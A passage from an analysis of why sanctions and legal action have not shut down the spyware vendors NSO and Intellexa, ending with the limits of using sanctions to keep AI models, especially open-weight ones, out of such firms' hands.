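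Intellexa is harder to restrain because it is a group of companies in several countries, and its owners can form new ones. It kept selling after the sanctions, and three of the people involved later got their sanctions lifted, which a criminal gang would struggle to do. Legal status exposes a company to lawsuits and sanctions, but it also lets the company hire lawyers, file petitions and lobby officials who may want to buy its products.

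NSO and Intellexa show that a government can identify a firm, blacklist it and even win against it in court without putting it out of business. The restrictions may still have reduced their sales. A vendor that lost half its customers would still show up in Google's reports, and nobody has published an estimate of how much either company would have sold without the restrictions.

Their use of AI is even harder to control. It is unclear whether the Entity List covers hosted models, but if the Treasury put NSO under the same sanctions as Intellexa, every American AI provider would have to refuse it service. The sanctions would not affect an open-weight model that NSO had already downloaded. Governments would then have to rely on controlling what NSO sells and punishing customers for what they do with it, and their record on both is poor.
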